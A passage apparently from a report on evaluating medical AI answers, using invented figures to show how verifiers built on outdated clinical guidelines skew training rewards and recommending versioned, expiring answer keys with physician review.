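Suppose three verifiers each judge 1,000 answers, and one of them passes every answer that agrees with the guideline in its corpus. The table gives invented figures for how many verdicts each verifier gets right.

| Guideline | Answer | Number | Guideline matcher | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Follows it, correct | 700 | 700 | 679 | 644 |
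| Sound | Departs from it, wrong | 220 | 220 | 209 | 198 |
| Outdated | Departs from it, correct | 50 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Outdated | Follows it, wrong | 30 | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| All | | 1,000 | 920 (92.0%) | 904 (90.4%) | 898 (89.8%) |

The guideline matcher has the highest accuracy and rejects all 50 correct departures. Verifier A, at 90.4% accuracy, rejects 40 of them. Verifier B has the lowest accuracy but accepts 35 of the 50.

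If the verifier only screens answers and all errors are equally bad, the guideline matcher is the best choice here because it makes the fewest errors. B wrongly rejects 56 ordinary correct answers to A's 21 and passes twice as many wrong departures.

For training, the choice is different. What matters there is whether correct answers to a question earn more than wrong ones on average, which depends on

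*D* = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

| | Guideline matcher | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* where the guideline is sound | +100 points | +92 points | +82 points |
| *D* where the guideline is outdated | −100 points | −60 points | +40 points |

Training with the matcher or verifier A pushes the model towards the wrong answer wherever the guideline is outdated. Verifier B makes more mistakes elsewhere, but it still favours correct answers in both groups. If B's mistakes vary between attempts, many should average out, whereas A's errors on outdated guidelines mostly push in the same direction. These figures assume that correct and wrong answers are spread across similar questions, so a real test should calculate *D* from several answers to each question.

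### Keeping answer keys up to date

Each answer in a key needs the same kind of record that a source has, plus a link to the recommendation it is based on. Old answers should stay in the record for questions about past care. If developers store the models' responses, they can rescore them against a new key without running the models again.

A score on a revised benchmark means little unless the developer reporting it states which version of the answer key it used. MedCalc-Bench's developers, for example, began posting revisions in November 2025, with brief release notes. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores that probably came from the original version, judging by Ye and colleagues' attempt to reproduce them.

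Each answer also needs an expiry date, perhaps a few months ahead for the lung cancer questions and a year for the liver ones. Developers should keep an expired answer but stop using it for rewards until someone has checked it. Some events should prompt a review sooner.

| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The issuer publishes a new version or withdraws the old one | Suspend every linked answer and check each against the new text |
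| A journal retracts a study behind the answer | Suspend the answer and rate the remaining evidence again |
| Most models agree on an answer that isn't in the key | Send the question to a physician |
| An independent recalculation disagrees with the key | Send the question to a physician |

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is useful evidence that the key is wrong, but not proof. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve got wrong according to the key. The auditor's objection to the key stood for 59 of these. On the other 35, the models may have shared a mistake.

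Physicians' time is the scarcest resource, and independent recalculation is a good way to choose which questions they review. For MedCalc-Bench, it reduced the questions most in need of review from 1,047 to 286, plus the 160 for which the Gemini copies produced no agreed answer. The physicians should work out their own answers before seeing either candidate answer, as they did for most of the 50 questions in that study. Two physicians per question would be better than one, since physicians also make mistakes and disagree.

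Reviewers should spend some of their time on questions where the recalculation agrees with the key. Five copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and if they have learned the same outdated rule that the key uses, their answers will match it. Checking a random sample of these questions against the issuer's current text is the only part of the process likely to find the error.
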